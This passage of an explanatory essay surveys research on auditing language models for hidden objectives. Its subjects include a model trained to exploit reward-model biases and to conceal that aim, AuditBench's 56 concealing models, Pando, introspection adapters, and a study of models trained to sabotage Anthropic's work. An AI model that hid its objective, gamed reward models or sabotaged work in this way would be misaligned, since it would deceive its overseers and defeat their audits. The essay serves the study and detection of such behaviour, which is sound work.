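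The replication replaced this second stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six answers and paired the two that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest. In a last round of DPO, they taught the model to keep its objective secret when questioned. The fiction gave the model a reason for secrecy, since one of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour.

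### A list of habits or an objective

This training could give a model a long list of habits without giving it the goal of scoring well with reward models. To test for this goal, Marks and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage. Their model had been trained on text saying that reward models favour these five behaviours, but it had not been trained to perform them. A model with only the trained habits has no reason to show the five behaviours, while one that seeks high scores does. Both the original model and the replicated one also exploited the held-out biases.

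This counts against the list of habits, but a model that had learned to do everything the documents describe would also pass. To address that possibility, in another test the model reads several news articles, one of which reveals a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. The preference belongs either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model whose objective is to please reward models in particular should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the gap between the two rates grew by 11 percentage points over training. The effect is modest, but it is better evidence of the objective than the held-out biases are, because the training documents did not contain the new preferences.

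### Where "it is a helpful assistant" fails

An answer usually earns a high score by being helpful, so the hidden objective and a wish to help produce the same reply to most questions. In one conversation from the replication, the assistant explains photosynthesis much as any assistant would. It then restates an efficiency of 3.5% as odds of 1:28, recommends two documentaries and urges the user to stay informed. A reader who assumed the assistant wanted to help would predict nearly every sentence except these additions.

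Such additions, like the woman's turn at the fork, may be too rare to make a forecast of helpful answers much less accurate, but they provide nearly all the evidence that the model has the hidden objective rather than a wish to help. An auditor who doesn't know the biases would need luck to ask a question that triggers one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew them, so they could write questions for which the two goals lead to clearly different answers. Their examples include a request for a traditional hummus recipe and a message from someone who has been vomiting blood for two days and wants home remedies. A helpful assistant would leave chocolate out of the hummus and tell the sick person to see a doctor.

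An auditor who has found the model's odd answers still has to work out whether a hidden objective causes them. The explanation that the model is a helpful assistant with some strange habits also fits every one of them after the fact. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do when it learns of a new bias.

### Four teams and an automated auditor

Four teams investigated the original model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The difference in access probably mattered, but only one team had limited access, so skill or luck could also explain the result.

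The successful teams used behavioural attacks, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. One behavioural attack has the model write the user's next message. The model was trained to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, so it may reveal more in another role. In the original model, 1.2% of these samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When the model instead continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did. Both methods failed almost completely on the replicated model after it was trained to conceal its objective, so their earlier success had depended on how well the original model concealed its objective.

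Searching the training data worked because documents from the first stage of training explained the objective's rationale, so a search for text about reward models would find them. The same approach may not work on other models. If a model acquired an unintended goal in ordinary training, as the CoinRun agent did, there might be no document describing it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, repeats the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

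The replication offers some evidence that one mechanism produces the different habits. A single feature of a sparse autoencoder was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the biases. However, it responds to chemistry and other technical text too, and the researchers did not try altering it. As with the probes on GPT-OSS-20B, activity alone does not show that the feature drives behaviour. The evidence would be much stronger if suppressing the feature reduced all the habits at once.

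### Fourteen behaviours in four versions

A method that finds one planted objective may fail on another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from chat transcripts demonstrating it. All the models then learned to conceal it, either by imitating answers that did not reveal it (SFT) or by a method that also penalised answers that admitted it (KTO).

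The auditor was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and sometimes had one more tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. This standard is lenient, because many people would include flattery and self-promotion among their ten guesses before asking the model anything.

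With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the target model continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote users' messages, and 51.6% when the tool set the first words of its answers. Altering the model's activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

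These averages hide large differences between the kinds of model.

| How the model learned its behaviour and concealment | Tools that read or alter activations, average change from chat alone | Raw text completion with a helper model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents, KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations, SFT | About 0 | Modest gain over chat |
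| Demonstrations, KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Text completion probably does so well on the first two kinds of model because those models were trained on plain documents and tended to reproduce them. On the hardest kind, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone. Someone who had tested these tools only on document-trained models would have badly overestimated how well the tools work.

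The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with dictated openings. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Tools that used activations did not help the agent find it. When the models wrote users' messages, however, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

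The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The agent sometimes had summaries that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but mistook it for sycophancy. A cheerful reply to a user fits both descriptions. The agent could have told them apart by checking whether the enthusiasm still grew when there was nothing to flatter the user about.

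### Scoring the name as well as the prediction

When researchers know what causes a model's behaviour, they can score whether a method identifies that cause separately from whether it predicts the behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) scored both in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed factors. An auditor saw ten decisions, proposed a rule, and used it to predict other decisions.

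The table gives results for models that had no training in explaining themselves. The F1 score is higher when the proposed rule names more of the true factors and fewer false ones. The gradient methods estimate how much each factor in the input affects the model's answer.

| Method | Decisions predicted, all rules | Factors named (F1), all rules | Decisions predicted, four-factor rules | Factors named (F1), four-factor rules |
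|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 34.0% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Examples and relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 78.4% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| Copying the most similar example | 65.1% | – | 59.0% | – |

For four-factor rules, relevance patching beats the examples alone by less than four points at predicting decisions, but by almost 23 points at naming the factors. Copying the most similar example predicts about as well as the other methods without naming any factor. An evaluation that scored only predictions would have shown little difference between these methods. Knowing the factors is not enough to predict well here because the auditor also needs the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the model's answer is no.

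Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to give false reasons for their decisions. An auditor given these reasons predicted slightly worse than one given only the examples (73.1% against 75.0%). Its F1 score for naming the factors fell much further, from 64.2% to 56.2%.

Known answers are especially useful for testing methods that have models describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a small add-on that made each model describe its planted behaviour. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reported 58.0% for text completion, so the lead may be small.

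They also applied the add-on to the replicated model with the hidden objective. Over 100 questions, the model named 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the add-on, but it never mentioned seeking high scores from reward models. A list of those 16 biases would help someone predict many of the model's odd answers, but it would leave out the reason for them. An auditor who didn't already know the objective might have taken the list for a complete explanation.

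Self-descriptions can also be consistently wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on seven planted behaviours and found that they missed some entirely and kept reporting other behaviours in their place. The paper's own method detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, though it needs the data used to train the model. An auditor is likely to trust an answer that a model gives every time, and can recognise the mistake only by already knowing which behaviour was planted.

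Sometimes an auditor should conclude that a model has no hidden objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two not. A human working with an automated agent classified all five correctly, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

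These benchmarks still provide less evidence about goals than their names might suggest. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are habits, such as inventing citations, and the rules in Pando are closer to policies than to goals. Marks and colleagues' model remains the clearest case of one objective producing many behaviours.

### How far planted objectives resemble natural ones

Models with planted behaviours might be easier to audit than models that develop a goal in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the planting method matters. They used seven training recipes to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

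How easily researchers could detect a quirk from the activations still varied widely, and the ranking of recipes changed from one quirk to another. One of the seven recipes mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident, and it often produced the models in which the quirk was hardest to detect. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on the first models' outputs. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the first models and 16.3% in the new ones. Success on a planted objective may therefore overstate how well the same method would work on one that arose naturally. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

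Planting can also damage a model and affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that a sample of the Pando models had become worse at ordinary conversation and produced reasoning that was easy to tell from the original model's. Both problems shrank after they retrained the models on the same rules with DPO. Models that regained more of their general abilities also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with one of the activation tools, so an unnatural model can make an audit harder as well as easier. According to Wang and colleagues, neither Marks and colleagues nor the AuditBench team reported checks on general knowledge, conversation or naturalness for their models, though AuditBench reports some tests of whether its models still follow instructions.

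A more basic problem is that the researchers may be wrong about what they have planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The AuditBench team had found that all its Llama models showed their behaviours more than the original model did, which is a weaker requirement. An auditor who fails to find a behaviour that a model seldom shows may not have made a mistake.

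The same doubt applies to objectives. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also trained a version of their model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones. This version exploited the trained biases more than the earlier version did but the held-out ones less, as if it had learned a list of habits. The researchers suspect that some of the answers it imitated didn't exploit the held-out biases when they could have, which trained the model not to exploit them either. Both versions were trained on the same documents, and the researchers intended both to have the same objective.

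Even the DPO version may not have quite the objective the researchers describe. In the test with news articles, it was only slightly more likely to follow a new preference when the preference belonged to a reward model, and the error ranges largely overlapped. It may be less able than the original model to pick up and apply a preference mentioned in passing, or it may have learned to do what the documents describe without caring much about reward models. An auditor who reported the second possibility would lose the game, because the official answer is the objective the researchers meant to train. To find out whether the auditor was right, the researchers could first check that the model can follow the new preferences when asked to, and then repeat the test.
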